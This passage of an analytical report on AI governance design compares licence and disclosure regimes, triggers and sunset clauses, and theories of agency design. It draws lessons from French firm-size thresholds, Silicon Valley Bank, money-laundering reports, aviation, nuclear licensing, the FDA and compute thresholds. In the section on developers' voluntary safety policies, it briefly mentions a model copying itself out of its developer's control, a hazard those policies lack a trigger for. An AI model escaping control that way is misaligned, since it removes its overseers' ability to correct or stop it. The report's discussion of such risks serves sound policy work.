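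| What happens | Loss with licence | Loss with disclosure | Regret with licence | Regret with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials apply the policy faithfully | 10 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| The threshold is far too low | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Opponents run the policy | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

The licence is the best option when the rules are set and run as intended. If the threshold is far too low, the licence delays ordinary models until officials approve them, while the disclosure duty mostly creates paperwork. Opponents who control a licence can refuse permits to companies they dislike or approve dangerous models. If they control a disclosure duty, they can ignore the reports, but outsiders can still read them.

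Let *p* be the chance that the rule is applied faithfully, and let the two failures be equally likely. The licence has an expected loss of 10*p* + 75(1 − *p*), where 75 is the average of 60 and 90. Disclosure has an expected loss of 25*p* + 35(1 − *p*). The licence is better only if *p* is above 40/55, or about 73%. The equal split matters little, since the figure would be 67% if every failure were a bad threshold and 77% if every failure were a hostile takeover. If faithful application requires both a sound threshold and willing officials, and these are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability above about 85%.

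A legislature that can't estimate *p* can use the minimax regret rule, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the better policy in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is 15 for disclosure and 50 for the licence, so the rule picks disclosure.

That answer depends on disclosure preventing a fair amount of harm. If developers publish documents that nobody acts on, each disclosure loss might be 40 points higher, at 65, 70 and 80. The licence then has the lower expected loss whenever there is any chance of faithful application. Its maximum regret falls to 10, while disclosure's rises to 55. The regret rule selects the licence once each disclosure loss is more than 17.5 points higher than in the table.

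Drafters can also try to repair the licence by having the law approve an application automatically whenever officials miss a deadline. Opponents could then no longer block a company by doing nothing. If this cut the loss under hostile control from 90 to 50, the required chance of faithful application would fall from 73% to 57%. But the repair works only against opponents who want to block applications. An official who wanted no oversight could approve every model by missing every deadline.

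Minimax regret ignores probability, so it can give a remote failure as much weight as a likely one. It also depends on which failures the analyst thinks to list. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI governance. This method reduces the danger of an incomplete list by testing each candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures, in order to find where it fails without first agreeing on a forecast. Someone still has to choose the range of futures and put a value on the losses.

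### Calendar dates, capability triggers and sunset clauses

A duty can start on a set date or after a specified event, and it can end automatically or continue until a legislature repeals it, with each choice risking a different error.

A calendar date is hard to dispute, but legislators must choose it before they know when the duty will be needed or when companies will be able to comply. Suppose a duty will become necessary at some moment in the next six years, with every moment equally likely. Each year the duty applies too early causes a loss of 1 unit, and each year it is needed but not in force causes a loss of 5. The best start date is when the chance that the duty is already needed reaches 1/(1 + 5), or one in six. This happens after one year, and the expected loss is 2.5 units. When starting late does much more harm than starting early, the duty should probably start before anyone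 is sure it is necessary. The calculation leaves out the possibility that legislators will postpone an early date when the compliance tools aren't ready, as EU legislators did.

A capability trigger starts the duty when a model can do something dangerous, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. It removes the need to forecast a date but depends on a test. In the same example, suppose that a missed warning would leave the duty switched off for three years, for a loss of 15 units. Ignoring false alarms, the trigger does better than the calendar date only if the test misses the danger less than one time in six. Mengesha argues that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen.

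The leading developers use capability triggers in their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear commitments but criticizes them for treating each hazard separately. For example, they have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and agencies would file plans stating what they would do if certain events occurred. A company that ignored its own plan could forfeit a bond. The registry might also score the plans and use the scores to decide who may sell to the government, which would give a hostile administration a new way to punish a company.

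Triggers are vulnerable to politics because someone has to declare that the event has occurred. An official who opposes the duty can delay it by commissioning another test or disputing the result. A backstop date limits this delay. If the duty starts on the trigger or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, the official can't put it off forever by refusing to decide.

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. The clause gets rid of obsolete laws, but it also lets opponents who could never have repealed a law end it by blocking its renewal. Suppose a law is equally likely to be necessary or obsolete when it comes up for renewal, and losing a necessary law does five times as much harm as keeping an obsolete one. Suppose also that without a sunset clause, attempts to repeal an obsolete law would fail 80% of the time. The clause is then worth having only if the renewal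 of a necessary law would fail less than 16% of the time. For a duty to publish test results, a compulsory review that leaves the law in force is probably safer. A power to halt a company's work is a better candidate for expiry, because its misuse could do more damage than its absence.

### Agencies that opponents help to design

In a 1989 chapter, Terry Moe explains why an agency's supporters write rigid laws. He argues that opponents also shape the agency before it opens, because supporters usually need opponents' votes. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, quotes its premise that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective".

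Opponents who can't stop an agency ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency's work, and the agency to have to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Supporters, who fear losing the next election, also accept designs they would never choose on technical grounds. They try to limit the number of political appointees, rely on professionals who will guard their own independence, and move decisions towards the courts. Presidents then add their own layer of structure, because voters hold them responsible for the whole government and they want to control it.

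Moe's cases include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace hazards. Labour unions secured many mechanisms to force the agency to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure. The 1970 law put inspection in the Labor Department, research in a health agency and appeals in an independent commission. Moe expects such early choices to last longer and matter more than later ones, even though opponents keep looking for chances to change them.

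The theory is limited as a guide to new laws because it can explain almost any structure after the fact, attributing a rigid agency to nervous supporters and a vulnerable one to their opponents. A drafter can still use it to prepare for bargaining. Opponents of an AI safety agency, for example, will probably demand a right of appeal when the agency places a model under stricter rules. If the duties are suspended during the appeal, a company with a weak case can still delay them for a year. If they apply during the appeal, the company still gets a hearing and the public keeps most of the protection. Supporters who expect to make concessions can decide beforehand which ones would weaken the protection least.

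### Procedures that bind later officials

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast were more optimistic about procedure. Their 1987 article proposed that much administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy after they have delegated it. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* lists the mechanisms. Agencies must collect and publish information, which makes it easier for politicians to punish them. Courts and affected citizens bear some of the cost of enforcement. The procedures also give certain groups a formal role, which makes it harder for an agency to adopt policies they oppose.

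Politicians need these controls in advance because correcting an agency afterwards often fails. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) demonstrates this with a model of bargaining. In a simplified version, a law's strictness can range from 0 to 10. The House wants 8, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 2, and they pass a law at 5. The agency then applies it at 3. The House and Senate object, but the president prefers 3 to 5 and vetoes any correction.

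If the agency sets the policy at 0, even the president wants something stricter. But the president will reject anything above 4, because it would be further from 2 than 0 is. The new law will therefore fall between 2 and 4. The three politicians can't restore the law they passed, even though their preferences haven't changed. The example explains how an official can undo a compromise by breaking up the coalition that agreed to it, since the president no longer wants the original deal once the agency has moved the policy to 3. It assumes that the politicians bargain only once and that Congress can't override the veto.

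Congress can respond by controlling how an agency decides. McCubbins and colleagues show this in air pollution law. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments gave the Environmental Protection Agency considerable flexibility in making rules, but in 1977 Congress required a more elaborate written record and a clearer statement of the reasons for each decision. An AI law could similarly require an agency to publish its evidence before raising a compute threshold. This would slow down an official trying to keep the threshold up to date as much as one trying to gut the law.

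Evidence is mixed on whether procedures help the groups Congress intends to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how a federal agency handled public comments on a reform of what Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. It found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit. This was one procedure in one programme, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. But AI developers are in a similar position to the doctors who expected to lose money, since they have the most at stake and have the resources to write detailed comments.

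Outside monitoring is also weaker when the danger is a rare catastrophe. McCubbins and colleagues describe a "fire alarm" system, in which politicians rely on complaints from the people a programme serves instead of inspecting the agency themselves. The future victims of an AI accident don't know they will be victims and have nothing to complain about yet. A developer's employees are much better placed to raise an alarm, if they can do so without losing their jobs.

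### Policies that "fail gracefully"

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, argues that too much AI policy depends on a cooperative executive branch. It says good policy should be "somewhat user-agnostic" because the allies of the people who write it will not always be in power. The essay borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where a well-designed aircraft can still land after an engine dies. Its main example is whistleblower protection.

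Most existing whistleblower channels protect people who report violations of the law, so they offer little to an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would cover reports of AI security vulnerabilities and of failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

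The bill also deals with officials who don't want to enforce it. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal district court if the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could therefore delay a claim for about six months, but could not block it indefinitely by not acting. This is an improvement on a procedure that only regulates what an agency does when it acts.

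The protection has limits. Asterisk concedes that a hostile department could issue a rushed or badly reasoned decision before the 180 days were up, though it would have to take a position on the record. Six months is also a long time for someone who has lost a salary, and a federal lawsuit is expensive. Winning would compensate the worker without requiring anyone to fix the model, so although the bill makes it safer to raise an alarm, some other law has to provide for a response.

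Asterisk proposes spreading technical expertise as well as legal authority. One proposal is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. Another is a federally funded network, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general evaluate AI products. Both would still be vulnerable to the political interference they are meant to withstand, because Congress could defund the office again and presidents appoint the trade commissioners. Although the network is meant to survive hostile political conditions, Asterisk thinks it could probably pass only under a Democratic president with at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

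According to the essay, the drawbacks of spreading authority are that it can slow down good policy and that some states will experiment badly. If three independent enforcers each have a 50% chance of being willing and able to act, the chance that at least one will act is 87.5%. If each also has a 10% chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one will abuse it is 27%. Spreading authority therefore suits tasks where one willing enforcer is enough and abuse does limited harm, such as hearing a retaliation claim or investigating a false safety report. It is poorly suited to the power to shut down a model. The gain is smaller if the enforcers belong to the same party and tend to fail together.

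*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) raises a different objection. It models governments that use AI in their own administration, where standard criteria and records make each decision easier to review. A successor with authoritarian aims who inherits this system can submit variations of a plan, watch which ones pass, and learn how to do harmful things that look lawful. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing review and lasting long enough to matter, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Limiting the successor to ten attempts lowers that to 40%.

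In Peterson's model, more codification (more standardized and repeatable review) makes open lawbreaking less likely to succeed but hidden abuse more likely to succeed, so the total risk can fall and then rise. For example, moving from low to medium to high codification might lower the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds from 50% to 20% to 15%, while raising the chance that hidden abuse succeeds from 10% to 20% to 40%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 55% to 36%, then rises to 49%. These figures are illustrative, and Peterson's results also come from assumptions rather than data on real governments.

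The argument applies to rules for AI developers only by imperfect analogy. Peterson is worried partly because an AI system would obediently process huge numbers of cases, whereas human officials disagree, hesitate and leak, and Labor Department investigators are still human. But the rushed decision that Asterisk describes is the kind of move Peterson has in mind. A hostile department could learn the minimum text needed for a rejection to hold up and reuse it for every worker who complained.

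Peterson's model separates auditability, which helps outsiders see and challenge a decision, from standardization, which helps insiders predict what will pass. In the model, auditability always lowers the risk, as does a faster way to challenge and reverse a decision, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. By that reasoning, the route to court is the strongest part of the whistleblower bill, but the department can close that route with a formally adequate rejection, which is its weak point. Congress could let workers go to district court even after the department had ruled against them, with the judge considering the evidence afresh. That would remove the reward for a rushed decision, but it would also mean more lawsuits and give less weight to an honest department's careful findings.

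## Natural experiments with thresholds, reports and licences in other fields

The formal models used invented losses and probabilities, and AI regulation is too new to provide many real ones, but older regulated industries have decades of records. In a natural experiment, a law or event, rather than a researcher, puts similar people or firms under different rules, and comparing them helps show what the rules do. The French labour threshold is the closest to a natural experiment. The banking, aviation and nuclear cases are more like histories, in which several things changed at once.

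### French firms that stop at 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a costlier procedure for collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated what these duties cost, using tax records on about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007.

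In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. French manufacturers followed such a line up to about 45 employees. Their numbers then spiked at 49 employees and dipped from 50 to about 58, after which the line resumed with the same slope but at a lower level. The spike comes from firms that stay below 50 employees to avoid the duties. The lower line suggests that larger firms also employ fewer people than they otherwise would, because the duties add to the cost of every worker.

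Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to this pattern and found that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly firms are assumed to become less efficient as they grow. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with most of the difference due to unemployment. Workers and large firms lose, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the duties. The calculation excludes benefits to society, such as savings in public healthcare if the safety committees prevent accidents.

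Part of the spike may be due to misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records, which employers can't easily manipulate, and found no spike. Many firms with 50 or more employees had declared 49 or fewer on their tax forms. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to understate their size by exactly one, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on, up to gaps of more than 20 employees. Tax officials had little reason to check the number because it usually didn't affect the tax bill.

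The false figure also helped firms avoid the labour duties, although those duties legally depended on a different measure, full-time equivalent staff. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but not at 50 full-time equivalent staff. Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting unlikely to explain much, since France threatened heavy fines and employed 2,190 inspectors. But the stepped pattern is hard to explain without misreporting, so the duties probably cost the economy less than 3.4% of GDP and protected fewer workers than the law intended.

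Researchers can see a spike in France because thousands of firms are close to the threshold. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so bunching among them would leave no visible pattern, and the French evidence is little help in predicting how many would stay under a compute threshold. But it is a reason to check the compute figure each developer declares, especially if the developer chooses how to calculate it, and a regulator could inspect every one of them.

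### Smaller steps and waiting periods

Firms bunch below a notch because crossing it can cost them more than they gain from growing. Suppose each extra worker, up to a firm's ideal size, adds €5,000 a year to its profit, and duties costing €50,000 a year begin at 50 workers. A firm with an ideal size of 55 would gain only €30,000 a year by growing from 49 workers to 55, so it stays at 49. The gain first matches the cost at an ideal size of 59. If there is one firm at each ideal size from 50 to 58, all nine stop at 49 and together employ 45 fewer people than they would like.

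If the same duties were split into five parts costing €10,000 each, starting at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 workers, each step would deter only the firm whose ideal size equals that threshold. Five firms would each hire one person fewer, so the total loss would fall from 45 jobs to five. But a firm with 70 workers would have only three-fifths of the duties, while the single threshold would have given it all of them.

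Splitting the duties works less well if most of the cost comes at the first threshold, for example because the firm must hire a compliance team. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the French duties as a one-off cost followed by a payroll tax. Garicano and colleagues doubted that the one-off cost was large, because firms that had already passed 50 employees in earlier years still bunched at 49.

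A law can also phase in duties over time. For much of the period that Askenazy and colleagues studied, a French firm needed a works council only after it had had at least 50 employees for 12 months of the past three years, and it then had another year to comply. This spares firms that grow only for a busy season, but it also leaves a growing firm outside the rules for up to two years. Such a delay can matter a great deal in bank regulation, though it matters little for works councils.

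### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act directed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, meaning cash and assets a bank can sell quickly. They also required stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion became exempt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains.

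Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it had about $212 billion in assets.

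In a review published the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, who missed some problems and were slow to act on others. It also blamed how it had applied the 2018 law and a policy change that had made supervision less assertive.

In the review's chapter on regulation, the Federal Reserve estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. In February 2023 the bank had 82.6% of the required amount, a shortfall of about $14 billion. A lighter version of the ratio was due to apply from late 2023, and the bank would have passed it with 102.5%.

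Those figures do not show that the old threshold would have saved the bank. Another $14 billion would have covered about a third of one day's withdrawals. The review said that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* adds that the ratio was not necessarily suited to catching this bank's problems, since it would have treated some of the troubled assets and deposits favourably. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the think tank American Action Forum, disputes the blame placed on the 2018 reform and points to inflation and the central bank's tightening of financial conditions. Still, the bank might have managed its money differently for years under the old rules, and calculations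 from its final balance sheet cannot show whether it would have.

There is stronger evidence that the transition itself caused trouble. About eight people supervised the bank while it was below $100 billion, many of them used to smaller institutions. In 2021 it moved into the large-bank group, and a new team of 20 took over. They inherited satisfactory ratings, which made downgrades harder to justify, and received a six-month extension for their first ratings. The enhanced liquidity standards did not apply until July 2022, and the first supervisory stress test was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed. Supervisors also hesitated to apply large-bank standards early because policymakers wanted lighter treatment for smaller banks.

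Phasing in duties made growth less costly for the bank but left a gap in oversight just when rapid growth was making it riskier. An AI developer can change even faster, and a two-year transition could outlast the model that triggered it. A lower tier can reduce this problem by making firms prepare before they reach the main threshold. For example, a bank at half the threshold could start submitting liquidity data and meeting its future supervisors.

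### When more reports carry less information

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that must report suspected money laundering to the government. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. If the fine is too low, the bank does not monitor transactions. If it is too high, the bank reports everything, and its reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

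The upper limit on a useful fine comes from the bank's decision about a transaction that looks innocent. Let β₀ be the chance that it is laundering anyway, *I* the chance that the government discovers laundering nobody reported, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank files even on innocent-looking transactions once the expected fine exceeds the cost of filing:

β₀ × *I* × *F* > *c*, or *F* > *c*/(β₀*I*)

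Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both laundering and legitimate transactions. About 8.3% of the transactions it flags as suspicious are laundering, compared with 0.11% of the others. If a report costs $50 and the government discovers one in ten unreported cases of laundering, the bank will report every transaction once the fine exceeds about $446,000. The share of reports that involve laundering then falls from 8.3% to 1%, no better than choosing transactions at random. If monitoring costs $20 per transaction, the bank will monitor only if the fine is above about $28,000.

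In the model, when laundering becomes more dangerous, the government investigates harder, so banks are more likely to be fined for a case they missed. If *I* doubles to 20%, the upper limit on the fine falls by half, to about $223,000. A legislature that raises fines because the danger has grown could therefore make reports less useful. Takáts suggests lower fines or a charge for each report, to discourage banks from filing just to protect themselves.

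In a 2006 draft, Takáts compared the model with American data. The number of suspicious-activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. Both trends fit the model, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Italian evidence shows that more pressure does not always produce worse reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until it reaches the upper limit. Italian banks may have been further below that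 limit.

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, lists about 20,000 connected to people under investigation in five FBI programmes. That is roughly one in 240, although many other agencies also use the reports. Investigators made more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data that year. A searchable database can make a report useful even if nobody read it when it arrived, a possibility that Takáts's model leaves out. But the database helps most when investigators already have a name to search for.

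### The $10,000 cash report

Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. The Treasury set this figure in regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and did not index it to inflation. If it had kept pace with consumer prices, it would have been more than $75,000 by 2025. The rule has therefore become much stricter without anyone deciding that it should, although people now use less cash. Banks filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025.

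Cash reports seldom start an investigation. According to FinCEN's figures, 11.7% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened that year began with a report of some kind, and 9.2% of those began with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of its cases. They are more useful as background, since in two-thirds of the division's new cases the main subject appeared in at least one.

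A fixed cash threshold is also easy to avoid. Criminals split large deposits into several smaller ones, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. The IRS later seized money from shopkeepers who had earned their cash legally but deposited it in small amounts. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Discretionary reports of suspicious activity, introduced in 1996, are harder to evade because the law leaves "suspicious" vague, but this also encourages banks to file too many.

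AI thresholds could go out of date within a few years instead of several decades, so indexing or regular review matters more for them. But prices are a poor guide to danger, and a compute threshold has no equally simple index. With only a few companies reporting, dilution would more likely come from long documents and automatic notices than from millions of separate filings, and an AI agency could call a company to ask which incidents mattered.

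### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

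The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, started its own reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union said that if the FAA wanted people to report, someone else had to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA took over receiving and analysing them, while the FAA paid for the system and granted limited immunity. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system.

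NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The immunity protects a person from a fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation, but it doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. According to a NASA briefing on the programme, the person must also have sent the report within ten days and have had no violation found against them in the previous five years. The change of recipient came with strong immunity, so we can't tell from the history which mattered more.

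By 2017, NASA's reporting system had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 hazard alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports (NASA, 2017). Pilots, like banks, have a selfish reason to file, but reports to NASA describe what went wrong, and its analysts look for hazards that others could encounter. The totals don't show how many accidents the alerts prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is.

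Some of this would carry over to AI. Engineers may describe a near miss more openly to a body that can't punish them or their employer. Confidentiality would be harder to protect, though, because so few companies train frontier models that readers could guess the company from a few technical details. A warning about one AI model may also be obsolete within months unless analysts can identify a cause that later models share, whereas aviation warnings stay useful for a long time because airlines fly similar aircraft for decades.

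### Nuclear licences, delay and cost

Operating a commercial power reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission charges applicants for its staff's time, so a longer review costs the applicant more. The company NuScale said it spent over $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design. The commission certified the design in January 2023, but the first project planned to use it was cancelled that November after its expected power price rose.

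At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, most of the delay came after licensing. The owners applied in 2008 to build two new reactors and received their licences in 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the early estimate. Its main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. The four-year review was a substantial delay, but faster licensing would not have fixed the contractor's problems.

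Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the earlier rise in nuclear costs. Safety requirements grew during the 1970s, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders sometimes had to redesign and rebuild parts of unfinished plants while paying high interest on their loans. But costs had started to rise before the accident. In a 2020 study of five decades of data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. This division is uncertain because some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation.

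South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its reported construction costs fell as it repeatedly built similar designs. Critics question those figures because the Korean industry supplied them. If the figures are roughly right, licensing alone does not make costs rise. Changing the requirements during construction and building a different design each time are more likely causes. This is a reason to settle a licence's conditions before a company commits most of its money, although a regulator must still be able to respond to a newly discovered danger.

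Licensing also gave opponents ways to stop a project. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion. Its licence depended on an evacuation plan, and local and state officials refused to take part in it. The commission eventually approved a licence anyway, but the owner had by then agreed to close the plant, and it never operated commercially. The officials may have been right that people could not evacuate in time, but requiring their cooperation gave them an effective veto either way.

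The safety evidence is hard to interpret too. No accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a known radiation death among the public. That could mean strict licensing worked, or that looser licensing would have been nearly as safe. Utilities that did not build reactors often burned coal, which kills people through air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide. A full assessment of a licensing requirement has to include the harm from whatever people use while they wait for approval.

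Both parties eventually supported faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2025). The act required the commission to include efficiency in its mission and to simplify several kinds of review, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It also lowered fees for advanced reactors. The reactor company Oklo expected the fee changes to cut its hourly licensing costs by at least half, Utility Dive reported.

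The commission has made some of these changes. The lower hourly rate took effect in October 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors. The commission has also moved to extend design certifications from 15 to 40 years and has limited its advisory committee's reviews to new and noteworthy issues. It is too early to tell whether reactors will become cheaper or less safe. The Congressional Research Service notes that some still doubt advanced reactors will be affordable. In May 2025, President Trump also ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so later results will not show the effect of the act alone.

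A licence that took four years to grant would be unworkable for most AI models, because several newer models would appear in the meantime. Developers also keep changing a model after release, whereas a reactor's design stays mostly fixed, so the regulator would need to decide which changes require a new review. An AI agency would have few applicants, so it could assign each one a dedicated team, as the NRC can. But it would also decide few cases, and each might involve technology new to its staff. The nuclear record is stronger evidence for clear deadlines and stable requirements than for or against licensing itself.

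### Drug approval and the errors people notice

Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. When a drug harms patients, they and their doctors can often identify the cause. When patients die because a useful drug was delayed, few of their families ever learn that it could have saved them.

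Thalidomide shows why caution can also be right. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of the sedative, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new requirements had greatly reduced the number of new drugs, and argued that they had harmed patients more than they had helped them.

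The invisible error can become visible if the people it harms organize. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency later created faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews became faster, but in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems later, which suggests that deadlines can lead officials to rush decisions.

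An AI licence would create a similar bias towards delay, but the developer's losses would be easier to see. A frontier developer knows how much revenue it loses each week and can tell legislators and reporters. The people who would have benefited from the model are harder to identify, and so are the people a refusal protects from a catastrophe. Officials could therefore be too cautious after an accident and too permissive after a long period without one. Clinical trials help the FDA resist such pressure by first measuring a drug's effects in a limited number of patients, but AI regulators have no equally established way to measure the chance of a rare catastrophe.

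## Measurements of compute thresholds and their substitutes

Before anyone has measured what AI models can do, a regulator has to decide which ones to examine. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly based this choice on training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

### Why regulators chose compute, and how they set the figures

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for basing thresholds on compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule usually ends up with a weaker product. Cost also keeps most small developers below the threshold. The paper estimates that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times that for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer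 used without seeing the model's design or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also supports governing AI through compute, partly because large computing clusters are hard to hide and a few firms dominate the chip supply chain.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters wanted to catch future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching that figure. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, which already covered a handful of frontier models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that neither text explains why its threshold isn't higher or lower.

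The American threshold of 10^26 was chosen in 2023 to be above every existing model, and it stayed in use after the order ended. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), reports that legislators in California, New York and Illinois put the figure in their frontier-AI bills, as did the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress. It became the threshold for coverage under laws passed two and three years after it was chosen.

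### How many models the thresholds cover

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and two with more than 10^26, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (median 81). Both ranges are 90% intervals.

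To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The forecast isn't a direct estimate of a regulator's caseload, because some of the models will never be offered in Europe or America, and companies that modify someone else's model may add to the total.

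An absolute threshold covers more models each year because the industry grows. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, which a small agency could plan for.

Later evidence complicates the forecast for 10^26. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Two public models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, so models trained with less compute have overtaken models trained with more.

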